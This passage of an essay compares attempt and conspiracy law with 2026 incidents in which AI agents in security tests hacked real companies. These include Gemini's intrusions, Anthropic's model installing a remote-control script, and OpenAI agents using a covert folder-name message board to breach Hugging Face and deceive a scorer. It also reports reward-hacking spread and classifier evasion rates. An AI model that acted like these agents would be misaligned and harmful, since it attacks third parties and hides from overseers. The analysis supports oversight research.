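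A failed attack is some evidence that an agent is less capable, and an agent that cannot get malicious code past an ordinary reviewer is less dangerous than one that can. But a single failure is very weak evidence, because an agent that succeeded against 95% of projects would still fail on its first try 5% of the time. Ten failures in a row against similar projects would be much more reassuring, since an agent with a 26% success rate would fail that many times in a row only about 5% of the time. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the agent tries often. With a 5% chance of success per project, an agent that approached 50 projects would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one, assuming the attempts were independent.

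A low rate may also rise quickly with the next model. In the same simulated evaluation, GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The researchers suggest that greater capability may explain part of the increase, because GPT-5.5 had usually held back because of practical obstacles. Astra's figure is hard to interpret, since the model stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Still, a developer who responded less strongly to GPT-5.5 because it delivered nothing would have had little time to reconsider before the rate rose.

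The outcome should largely decide what somebody owes the victims. The company whose database Mythos 5 entered needed to learn about the breach, replace its credentials and check what the agent had seen. The GitHub maintainers had no compromised project to repair. Civil law generally works this way, since a person who sues for negligence has to show some damage, however careless the other side was. Like Williams's lorry driver, a company whose agent harms somebody may owe help and an apology even if nobody could have foreseen the accident.

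The GitHub attack still left harm to repair. It took up the time of people who had not agreed to take part in a test, and some of them may now trust strangers' contributions less. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notified the users the agent had contacted. The cleanup also removed a danger, because the agent had left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents in the same evaluation found and used them.

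AISI's response roughly followed these distinctions. AISI (2026) called the incident serious although it had caused no real-world harm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designed the tests. These measures address what agents might do next time, so they would have been just as necessary after a successful attack.

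### Trivial failures

One objection to treating every failure as seriously as a success is that agents fail constantly. The agent in the company's network might request dozens of closed files in a day, and investigators who gave each request that much attention would never finish.

Equal treatment means giving a failed attempt the response it would have received if it had worked. Most failures are minor because the attempts would have done little harm even if they had succeeded. For example, if an agent is denied access to a file it does not need, the request calls for a log entry at most, because opening the file would have called for no more than that. But if a firewall blocks the agent as it copies the whole customer database to an outside server, the operator should respond as if the copy had gone through, apart from notifying customers and repairing the damage.

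Waiting for harm is also a poor way to choose cases to investigate, because successful attacks can go unnoticed. After its July review, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had detected the intrusion.

Investigators still need to decide which failures to examine first. The most useful measure is probably the harm the conduct was likely to do if it worked. The US federal guidelines for sentencing fraud have long used a similar measure, counting the loss the defendant intended if it is greater than the actual loss. Intended harm is a less reliable measure for AI agents, because an agent may sincerely intend only to solve an exercise. Investigators can instead ask what harm a careful observer would have expected. AISI did much the same when it assessed each of the 19 actions for its potential to cause real-world harm. By that measure, malware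 in a public software project ranks high, because anybody who uses the project might install it.

How close the attempt came also matters, but closeness can mean either how little the agent still had to do or how nearly the defences failed. The GitHub agent had very little left to do. A narrow escape is a good reason to strengthen the defences, but the response to the agent should depend on what it had done. Otherwise, an agent that met an inattentive maintainer would receive a harsher response than one that did the same things to an alert maintainer. The federal guideline similarly withholds leniency from a defendant who had nothing left to do.

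This reduces the influence of luck without removing it, since an agent may stop early only because it meets an obstacle early, which Nagel would call circumstantial luck. In the simulated evaluation, neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 delivered malicious code, so a scale based only on how far they got would rank them about equally at that last stage. But GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not going further, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

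Courts have to judge an attempt from a single occasion, but an overseer can re-run an agent in a simulation, starting just before the obstacle that stopped it and with that obstacle removed, and count how often it goes on to attack. If GPT-5.5 attacked in most of these re-runs, its lack of successful attacks would be due almost entirely to the obstacles it had met. The reliability of the count depends on how closely the simulation matches the original situation.

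## Agents that stopped partway

Some agents in the 2026 incidents broke off an attack without anyone telling them to. The criminal-law term for this is renunciation, voluntarily and completely giving up a crime after beginning it. Legal systems differ on whether it should excuse an attempt. Developers have treated such stops as good news about their models. In September 2026, Google cited three of them as a reason it had not told the public that its Gemini model had broken into three companies.

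### Gemini and the three companies

The break-ins happened in May, during a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular ran. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Gemini had to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company with the same name as a real one. An internet connection was open by mistake. Gemini got into one company's protected system by guessing passwords, and into two others with credentials it found in a public repository. Google says Gemini ended each intrusion as soon as it determined that the company was real.

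Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but Google confirmed them publicly only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. According to the Journal's summary, quoted in Willison (2026), Google stayed silent because the model had not harmed the companies and had stopped immediately each time. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that "the model acted appropriately", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). Google has notified the companies, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that Google has not named them or the version of Gemini involved.

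Lack of harm is a weak reason to say nothing about these cases, because harm depends partly on luck. The fact that the agents stopped deserves more attention, since it might reveal something about the model. A similar case at Anthropic, which the company has studied in much more detail, suggests how much it might reveal.

### The internal model's attack

Anthropic's internal research model tested whether its internet connection was real and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then scanned about 9,000 targets and tried to break into several systems near its original target on the network. It got into one that belonged to a real company, using simple methods like reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. It downloaded files and installed a script that would let it control the machine remotely. About 470 actions after the break-ins began, it recognised the name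 of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped attacking it.

In July, Anthropic described this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, but added that the model should have stopped sooner. The other two models in its July report kept going despite signs that their targets were real. Anthropic thought the difference might mean that more advanced models respond better, but said it would need more testing to be confident.

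### Renunciation in law

Section 5.01(4) of the Model Penal Code gives a defence to a person who abandons an attempt, or otherwise prevents the crime, in circumstances that show "a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". Renunciation is not voluntary if the person gives up even partly because new circumstances make the crime harder or getting caught more likely, as when a robber runs away from a police siren. It is not complete if the person is only waiting for a better moment or moving on to a similar victim, as when a robber decides to rob the shop next door instead.

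The drafters included the defence because someone who sincerely gives up a crime is probably less dangerous than someone who carries on, and because it gives people a reason to stop. The defence also makes the Code's early threshold for attempt easier to accept, because a person who has taken a substantial step can still avoid conviction by giving up the crime.

Many American courts reject abandonment as a defence once an attempt has begun. Federal appeals courts have generally done so, including the Sixth Circuit in United States v. Shelton (1994), and English law does not recognise the defence either. On this view, attempt is itself a crime, and remorse cannot undo a completed crime. In People v. Staples, a 1970 California case, a mathematician rented an office above a bank and drilled several holes partway through the floor towards the vault. He later told police that the life of a bank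 robber had come to seem absurd to him. The court upheld his conviction for attempted burglary because the drilling had gone beyond preparation and his later change of heart was no defence.

German law is more generous. Under section 24 of the Criminal Code, a person escapes punishment for an attempt by voluntarily giving up the crime or preventing its completion. Their motive doesn't have to be admirable, as long as they believed they could go on and chose not to. What they must do depends on how far they have got. A poisoner who has not yet served the drink can pour it away, but one whose guest has swallowed it must get the guest to a doctor in time. If the guest would have survived anyway, a sincere effort to save them is enough.

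### Whether the stops were voluntary and complete

If Google is right that Gemini mistook the companies' systems for part of the test, its stopping was probably not renunciation. The model would not have meant to enter a real company's systems without permission, so it would have had no criminal purpose to give up. It would be like a person who walks into the wrong house and leaves on seeing a stranger's furniture. The prompt exit supports the claim that the mistake was sincere, but it does not show that the model would abandon a harmful plan it had knowingly adopted.

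Nothing suggests that either Gemini or Anthropic's model stopped for fear of getting caught. However, both models were looking for hidden information that a real company would have no reason to hold, so discovering that the company was real made the attack pointless as well as wrong. A thief who leaves a safe alone because it is empty has not voluntarily renounced theft. Similarly, Rizzo's group would not have renounced robbery by driving away from a man who turned out not to be Rao.

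The internal model noticed that the machine it had compromised was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge. It may have stopped because it had no right to be there or because it expected to find nothing useful. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but thought the company's database held the answer to its exercise, and carried on. An overseer could separate the two motives by re-running an agent with a hint that the real company's server holds the answer. If the agent still left, lack of permission would be a much more likely reason.

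The internal model also probably did not stop completely. The run continued for about 90 more actions. At the last few points where Anthropic's investigators asked the model about its targets, only about 10% to 30% of its answers described them as real. In a separate experiment, the investigators replayed its earlier deliberation with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model never attacked the real targets in these replays, but it always began looking for simulated ones. Attacking a simulated target would be harmless, but a model that has already mistaken strangers' computers for part of an exercise could easily do so again while it searches.

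Even a complete stop would not have undone some of what the agents had done. Anthropic's model had already taken files and left its script on the company's machine, and Gemini had entered three systems. Renunciation is a defence to an attempt but not to a completed crime, so a human intruder who knew he lacked permission would still be guilty of unauthorised access after logging out. Under German law, too, a person who withdraws from an attempt remains liable for any lesser crime already completed.

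Stopping also did not alert anyone who could help. Google learned of its incidents from Irregular, and Anthropic found the internal model's attack during a review in late July, so the companies went weeks without a warning. If the agent in the company's network copied some customer records to an outside server and then realised that this was forbidden, it should tell its operator what it copied, where the copies are and which credentials it used, not just return to its sales report. Developers should also tell the people affected, even if the agent stopped, because those people still need to check what it saw or changed.

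### Measuring what courts have to guess

Under the probable-desistance test, whether there was an attempt at all depends partly on whether the person would have stopped without interference. Wisconsin's attempt statute similarly requires conduct showing that the person would commit the crime "except for the intervention of another person or some other extraneous factor".

Courts can only guess whether someone who was stopped partway would have turned back, so judges tend to ask what an ordinary person would do at that stage, though an ordinary person would not have set out to commit the crime. Even when someone does turn back, as Peaslee did a quarter of a mile from his workshop, the court has evidence from only one evening and can't tell how close the decision was.

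Anthropic re-ran its internal model many times from the point where the model had recognised the real company, for up to ten actions each time. The model backed down in only 5.5% of the re-runs. The stop that had encouraged Anthropic in July may therefore have been lucky, and most copies of the model would have kept attacking for at least a little longer.

Whether the model stopped did depend on the evidence that the target was real. When the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, the model never backed down. When they wrote the opening of its reasoning for it, the model backed down in every re-run if the opening said the target was real, in 14% if the opening was neutral, and in none if it said the internet was simulated. The model was apparently willing to leave real companies alone, but it rarely concluded that its target was real.

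Under the probable-desistance test, a court that saw only the original run would conclude that the model was likely to stop, because it did. If the court also saw the re-runs, it would probably find an attempt, assuming the model had the necessary purpose, because the model would usually have continued without interference.

Ten actions is a short period, however, and the model might often have stopped later. If each further block of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 50% chance of stopping within about 120 actions and a 90% chance within about 410. But the chances may not be independent, because a copy that has explained away the company's name once may keep doing so indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which pattern is more likely.

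Newer models were not reliably better at this point in the transcript. Mythos 5.1 backed down about 14% of the time, while Opus 5 never did. Neither model had produced the earlier part of the run, so they might act differently in their own runs.

A model's statements about what it would do also predict its actions poorly. Investigators asked the internal model whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real, and 225 of its 300 answers were no. It then continued with its task in 210 of those 225 cases, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

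These results are a reason for caution about Gemini. McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, reports that Google presented the incident as proof that its safeguards work. Three stops out of three are better evidence than one, but a model that stopped only 37% of the time would still stop all three times in about 5% of cases. Google could learn far more by re-running Gemini many times from a point shortly before each stop.

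### Reminders and ways out

Anthropic also tested what would make Mythos 5 stop during the PyPI run. The investigators inserted a user message near points where the model had taken harmful actions, stating that only the systems, services and accounts named in the task were in scope. They varied the number of turns between the message and the point where the model had to choose.

| Position of the reminder | Re-runs in which Mythos 5 stopped |
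|---|---:|
| Immediately before the choice | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could follow the rule, but the rule's effect weakened after just a few turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this momentum and also saw it in the internal model and Opus 4.7. People show a similar pattern. Staples told the police he had gone back to the office several times partly because of the time, money and effort he had already invested.

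The 0% figure is the most relevant to the probable-desistance test, because a reminder is itself outside interference. The 90% figure is more useful to operators. It suggests that stating a rule at the start of a long task is not enough, and that a system should repeat it just before an agent opens an outside connection or uses a new credential. A reminder cannot replace a block, however, because one re-run in ten still went ahead.

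The re-runs in which the internal model could end its task suggested that agents also need a way to stop. In a fourth Anthropic incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the exercise with a command, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented this. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also looked for other targets, broke into a stranger's machine and read one person's private information. Because it carried on, it does not qualify for renunciation, although the person who designed the exercise had given it no working way to stop.

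German lawyers sometimes call the withdrawal rule a golden bridge that lets an offender go back. A developer can build something similar into training by rewarding a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic had early versions of such training tasks when it made Mythos 5, but it did not use them to train the released version, partly because its staff found that version more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. The developer has to reward stopping before an intrusion, because a model rewarded for breaking in and then leaving might learn to do both.

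### Releasing a risk

An agent that can still stop has perhaps not yet done anything blameworthy. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan defend this view for people in *Crime and Culpability* (2009), arguing that people deserve blame for choosing to impose unjustified risks on others. Someone who plans to shoot a neighbour tomorrow has not yet made that choice, because he will have to decide again when the time comes. He becomes culpable when he does something, such as pulling the trigger, that creates a risk he believes he can no longer control by his own reason and will.

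On this theory, Sawyer and Rizzo were not yet culpable for the killings and the robbery they intended. Courts that convict people for a substantial step treat them as if they had already made a choice they still had to make. The theory also makes a defence of renunciation unnecessary, since a person who turns back in time has done nothing that requires a defence.

Under Alexander and Ferzan's theory, a man aiming a loaded gun at somebody is not culpable for attempted murder until he pulls the trigger, which critics find hard to accept. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that he may already be culpable for the terror he causes and for the risk that the gun goes off by accident. That reply leaves out his resolve to kill, which also seems wrong. But their theory concerns blame, so the police could still intervene earlier on other grounds.

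The argument can still apply when an agent may have less than a second to reconsider, because the theory depends on whether the agent has another decision to make, and an agent usually makes one at every turn. The internal model had hundreds of turns in which it could have stopped. Alexander and Ferzan would not blame it for future conduct merely because it was unlikely to use those chances, but an overseer who has to protect the company on the other end cannot ignore that probability.

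Running many copies of an agent creates a different difficulty, because each copy controls only its own actions. Suppose 50 copies reach the point of attacking a real company, and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping. On average five will attack, and the chance that all 50 stop is only about 0.5%. The person who started them may have released a risk before any single copy did. An operator who knows these figures and launches the copies with no way to halt them makes the kind of choice that Alexander and Ferzan consider culpable.

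If the operator can halt the copies, it still has some control over the risk. This does not reduce the agent's culpability in the same way, because under the theory culpability depends on what the actor can control. A poisoner is no less culpable because a bodyguard might knock the glass away. The operator's control also depends on its monitoring. Anthropic tested a classifier that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because the internal model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic reports that its newer live monitors reliably catch both.

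The release of a risk would come too late as a red line for halting an agent, for much the same reason as the last act would. It is more useful for deciding how much a stop should count in an agent's favour. Mythos 5 could have abandoned its malicious package without consequences at any time before publishing it, but afterwards it could not control who installed it. The internal model's remote-control script was likewise a risk that would outlast the run unless somebody removed it. If the agent in the company's network stops before sending any customer records, the operator has nothing to recover. Once the records are on an outside server, the agent can delete them, but neither it nor the operator can be sure that nobody has copied them.

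## Joint preparation: the attack on Hugging Face

When several agents attack together, one can stop without ending the attack. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some searched for passwords or handed out tasks, while others arrived after the first break-in and helped extend it. The tests of attempt apply to one person's conduct, and many of these agents had done little individually. Criminal law has separate offences for planning a crime together, which prosecutors can charge at an earlier stage than attempt.

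### Sixty-five hours

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks, an agent cannot retrieve the code through the specified flaw.

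OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there and use their names as messages. About 1,200 agents found this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

Within an hour of the first message, another agent suggested a way to calculate the hidden codes without hacking. But the agents had read the benchmark's paper and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the codes. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting the calculated codes. Instead, hundreds of them worked on ways to deceive the scorer. They became interested in Hugging Face because they hoped data stored there would show how the scorer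 worked.

The table gives the time from each event until an agent first ran its own code on Hugging Face's machines. All times are in UTC. The time of the first internet access comes from OpenAI, and the others come from Wijk and colleagues.

| Time | Event | What an observer could have known | Hours left |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches the public internet | The isolation had failed | 88 |
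| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent posts the first message on the main board | Supposedly isolated agents were communicating, with no sign of a plan to attack another company | 65 |
| 9 July, about 08:00 | An agent asks for Hugging Face credentials | Agents wanted a dataset whose owner had restricted access | 56 |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working credentials and posts them | Agents had strangers' logins and knew that they worked | 30 |
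| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent reads files from a Hugging Face server | Agents had got into another company's systems | 11 |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs code on Hugging Face's machines | Agents could start to take control of the systems | 0 |

The first message only asked for ideas about an impossible task, but it would have been a good place for a red line. Agents that are supposed to be isolated have no assigned reason to write to each other, so such a message is much more unusual than a failed login. The 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the 20,000 or more agents OpenAI launched, but about 58% of those that used the board. This comparison relies on hindsight, since the board might never have led to an attack if nobody had found credentials. Still, OpenAI could have halted the tests at the first message without predicting anything about Hugging Face.

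The credentials were much stronger evidence of a plan to get into someone else's systems, and 30 hours is plenty of time to halt a test. Drawing the line at the first file access would still have left 11 hours before an agent ran code, but by then Hugging Face's server had disclosed confidential information.

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, stopped the attack by shutting the agents out on 13 July, after they had gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and copied four private code repositories. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two incidents the next day.

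OpenAI reports that a security tool had already raised an alert on 27 June about a previous batch of ExploitGym agents. Staff found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After the store crashed on 4 July, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff replaced the store, which erased the message board, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a failure to act on several warnings.

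OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company made the assessment after it knew what to look for. In June, a tool did detect the problem, but staff decided it was not serious enough to halt the run. A red line with a fixed response would not have left that decision to them.

### How the law treats plans made together

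Solicitation is asking or encouraging someone else to commit a crime, with the purpose that they commit it. Under the Model Penal Code, the offence is complete once the person makes the request, even if the other person refuses, as Peaslee's employee did.

Conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and it does not require a substantial step. Many American statutes, including the general federal one, require an overt act by at least one of the conspirators, but this can be as minor as making a phone call or renting a car. The Code does not require an overt act for the most serious felonies, and English law never requires one. Rizzo and his companions would have been easy to convict of conspiracy, because they had agreed on the robbery and their drive was an overt act.

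In Callanan v. United States (1961), Justice Felix Frankfurter justified treating agreements so strictly on the grounds that people who work together are more likely to succeed and less likely to change their minds. Both reasons apply to the agents on the message board. They shared discoveries that no single agent had made, and some agents that had described certain conduct as outside their task went along with it because others were already doing it.

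It is less clear whether AI agents can agree to anything. If an agreement means that each party commits to doing something and the others rely on it, the agents made many on the board. They accepted assignments, announced deadlines and used words like "HOLD" and "VETO" to stop each other from interfering with shared work. Some promised to run experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. When one of them tried to delay, another pressed it to "please honor commit", and the first agent decided to go ahead.

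It is also unclear whether the agents count as the two or more parties that a conspiracy needs, because about 95% of them were copies of a single research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. However, the copies had different tasks, budgets and information, and they sometimes disagreed. Frankfurter's reasons depend on what cooperation adds to a plan, so they apply to cooperating copies as well, though agents that think alike may be less likely to talk each other out of a bad idea.

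### What each agent did

The agent that had started the board also began the search for Hugging Face credentials. On the morning of 9 July, it found a dataset there that might be useful, saw that the owner had to approve access, and asked whether anyone had credentials. This was close to solicitation, but the request was ambiguous because another agent might have had a login it was allowed to use. Asking for a stranger's login would have been enough for solicitation.

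About a day later, an agent removed most of the ambiguity when it found the credentials exposed on the internet, checked that they worked and posted them for everyone. (OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues count two.) If a person had done this, even testing strangers' logins might already have been unauthorised access. Posting them for other agents to use was also good evidence of a shared plan. A prosecutor could argue that a conspiracy existed by then, 19 hours before any agent read files from Hugging Face's server. Under the substantial-step test, a court might also find an attempt to get into the company's own systems at this point. A court that required dangerous proximity would probably not find one until an agent had made the malicious dataset that it used to extract the files.

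The coordinators are the clearest conspirators. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's machines went on to direct others and divide the attack among them. Another agent, which had organised much of the work on deceiving the scorer, sent out roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Most of those assignments had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so they don't make it responsible for the whole attack. But once the attack was under way, it told other agents to look for routes from Hugging Face's network to the programs in the benchmark. This was solicitation, because it asked them to extend a break-in, and it was also evidence of agreement.

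An agent that only read the board would not be a conspirator, because knowing about a crime is different from agreeing to it. American and English law also generally do not require bystanders to report crimes, but developers can reasonably expect more of their agents. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another noted that there was no user to notify. Developers could address both reasons by telling agents to report such things and giving them a way to do it.

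Late joiners are more like the coordinators than the readers. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one of them showed that it could read files from the server. Most late joiners never formally agreed to anything, but courts can infer an agreement from conduct, and an agent that sees an attack in progress and takes over part of it has joined the plan. In general, a person who joins a conspiracy late is not guilty of crimes the others have already committed. The first break-in should therefore not count against an agent that arrived at noon on 11 July, even though the agent knew it was joining an attack.

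### What the agents wanted

The evidence that these agents knew they lacked permission is stronger than it was for Mythos 5 or Opus 4.7. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

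Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent decided that another's activity was malicious and stayed out of it. A second asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The vetoing agent had the same handle as the one that had found the credentials, so it apparently objected to deceiving a person while it was helping to break into a company.

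The investigators also examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier runs, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents or the group. Learning about the scorer appeared to be the main motive for about 60%. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail. They warn that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so it may have made the motives sound better than they were. The messages on the board also show a preoccupation with the scorer.

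The agents' ultimate aim was to cheat on a test, but they also intended the break-in as a means to it, as Bob intended to burn his garage. If two people plan to break into a school and steal exam papers to cheat, they may have made only one agreement. In Braverman v. United States (1942), the Supreme Court held that a single agreement to commit several crimes is one conspiracy. The burglary and the cheating would still be two separate attempts, because each can succeed or fail without the other.

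The agents began trying to cheat on 8 July, before they had any plan to break into Hugging Face. Most agents that cheat never try to break into a company. According to OpenAI, cheating in training usually involves finding answers on public websites or in a project's code history. By 11 July, the break-in had succeeded but the cheating had not. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably before they could submit their answers. An overseer who looked only for cheating might have recorded the attack as an unfinished attempt to inflate a score and missed the completed break-in.

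### Whether rejecting one act prevents the next

Even if OpenAI had seen the credentials on 10 July, cancelled them and told the agent that found them to stop, the other agents would still have read that searching for exposed logins worked. In 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond to one another's cheating.

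The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would always fail it. Their instructions prohibited tricks to pass the test and required them to report any task they could not complete. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

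Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that other agents learn from an accepted cheat both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. A rejection can withdraw the permission, but the agents have still seen how the cheat works.

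Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. This is a good argument for drawing a red line early, because an overseer who waits for a serious act may let pass several milder ones that other agents may then take as approved.

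It also matters whether the same agents continue. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, although the new problem's record was empty. Among agents whose first record had also been empty, 32% cheated on the new problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. An overseer who finds a board like OpenAI's should therefore delete the messages and also replace every agent that has read it with a new copy.

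The history of OpenAI's software store suggests that even this may not be enough. The company erased the first board, but it had trained the research model while agents were using the board, and the training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. New copies of the model could therefore reinvent the board without reading any old messages. On 19 July, agents from another internal model also found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator control. Later agents in the AI Security Institute's tests similarly reused accounts that one agent had left for them.

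Vaid's experiments involved much milder misconduct, and most used a single OpenAI model and a first cheat that the researcher had planted. They are evidence that exposure can spread rule-breaking, but they do not show how often it would spread an attack on a company. Models also respond differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

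### Criminal in substance

Slabe (2026) argues in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that a human who carried out the attack would have committed several offences, but that the agents committed no crime in law because an AI agent is not a legal person. Prosecutors cannot easily charge the company instead, because American and English law generally require a human employee or manager with a guilty mind.

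The first half of the argument is persuasive. The agents got into systems that they knew belonged to Hugging Face, and many recognised that nobody had authorised it. A human defendant would have trouble claiming a mistake. The second half also seems right about the computer-crime offences that would apply to a human hacker, because these usually require somebody to know about the unauthorised access. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI knew about the attack while it was happening. Staff knew in June that agents were misusing the software store, but that is much less than knowing that they would break into another company.

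Slabe proposes a new offence, modelled on a British law against failing to prevent fraud. A company would be guilty if an AI system it had developed and deployed, including for internal use, caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company could prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not have to show what the agents intended. A trial would rightly focus on the decision to let the June run continue. But the offence requires harm, so it would not have applied if somebody had halted the agents on 10 July, when they had credentials but had not yet used them to cause harm. The offence would give companies a reason to draw early red lines, but it would not specify where to draw them.

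Conspiracy law applies before any harm occurs, but critics have long objected that it covers people who did very little. Justice Robert Jackson called it an "elastic, sprawling and pervasive offense" in 1949. The objection is strongest against the rule in Pinkerton v. United States (1946), under which a conspirator can be guilty of reasonably foreseeable crimes that the others commit to further the plan. Daniel Pinkerton was convicted of his brother's liquor-tax offences although he took no part in them and was in prison during some of them. The Model Penal Code rejects this rule. Applied to the message board, the Pinkerton rule could make an agent that had briefly tested one login responsible for everything the others did on Hugging Face's servers.

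The objection has little force against a pause, because a pause blames nobody. Vaid's results are a reason to pause even the agents that had only read the board. The objection matters more when a company decides what to say about a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents. One of its copies ran code on a Hugging Face server, another read ten protected rows of a dataset, and others only posted messages. A fair account of Sol should describe what its own copies did, without attributing the research model's conduct to them.

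Copies of the same model are harder to separate than human conspirators. A person who did little may have a very different character from the leader, but most of the agents that only read the board ran on the same model as those that led the attack. Some may have done less because they arrived later or ran out of time. OpenAI had stopped using the research model by 25 July. Treating people with such different levels of involvement alike would be unfair, but it was a sensible response to copies of one model, since any of them might have led the attack in other circumstances.

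## Terrorism laws that punish preparation

Conspiracy requires at least two people, so it does not cover someone who prepares a crime alone. Since 2001 several countries have filled this gap for terrorism with preparation offences, statutes that make preparing for a particular grave crime an offence in itself. Vermont's legislature kept the substantial-step requirement in its response to the Sawyer case, but the British, German and Australian laws also cover earlier preparation. These three laws are the closest legal precedent for a red line that would stop an AI agent while it is planning or acquiring resources.

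### Section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006

Section 5 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence for a person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help somebody else commit them, to engage in "any conduct in preparation for giving effect to his intention". The person need not have a particular attack in mind. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

The government drafted the *Terrorism Act 2006* after the London bombings of July 2005 (Lowe, *Preparation of Terrorist Acts, Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*). The official explanatory notes justify section 5 on the grounds that attempt requires an act that is more than merely preparatory and conspiracy requires an agreement. Both also require a specific offence, so neither covers someone with only a general intention to carry out terrorism. A man acting alone who collects chemicals but has not yet chosen a target is therefore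 guilty of neither.

Section 5 relies much more on intention than attempt law does. The conduct can be as ordinary as buying a rucksack, and prosecutors can prove the purpose entirely from other evidence. But they must prove that purpose, and recklessness is not enough.

The definition of terrorism also limits the offence. Under British law, terrorism generally means serious violence, serious damage to property or similarly dangerous acts meant to influence a government or intimidate the public. The person must also aim to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

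### The Boular sisters

In June 2018 a jury convicted Safaa Boular, a London teenager, of two section 5 offences, one concerning a plan to join Islamic State in Syria and the other a plan to attack the British Museum. The Court of Appeal (2019) reproduces the charges, which list the acts the prosecution treated as preparation. The first offence covered 15 months, and its list begins with conducting a relationship with an Islamic State fighter in Syria, whom she had met online and planned to join.

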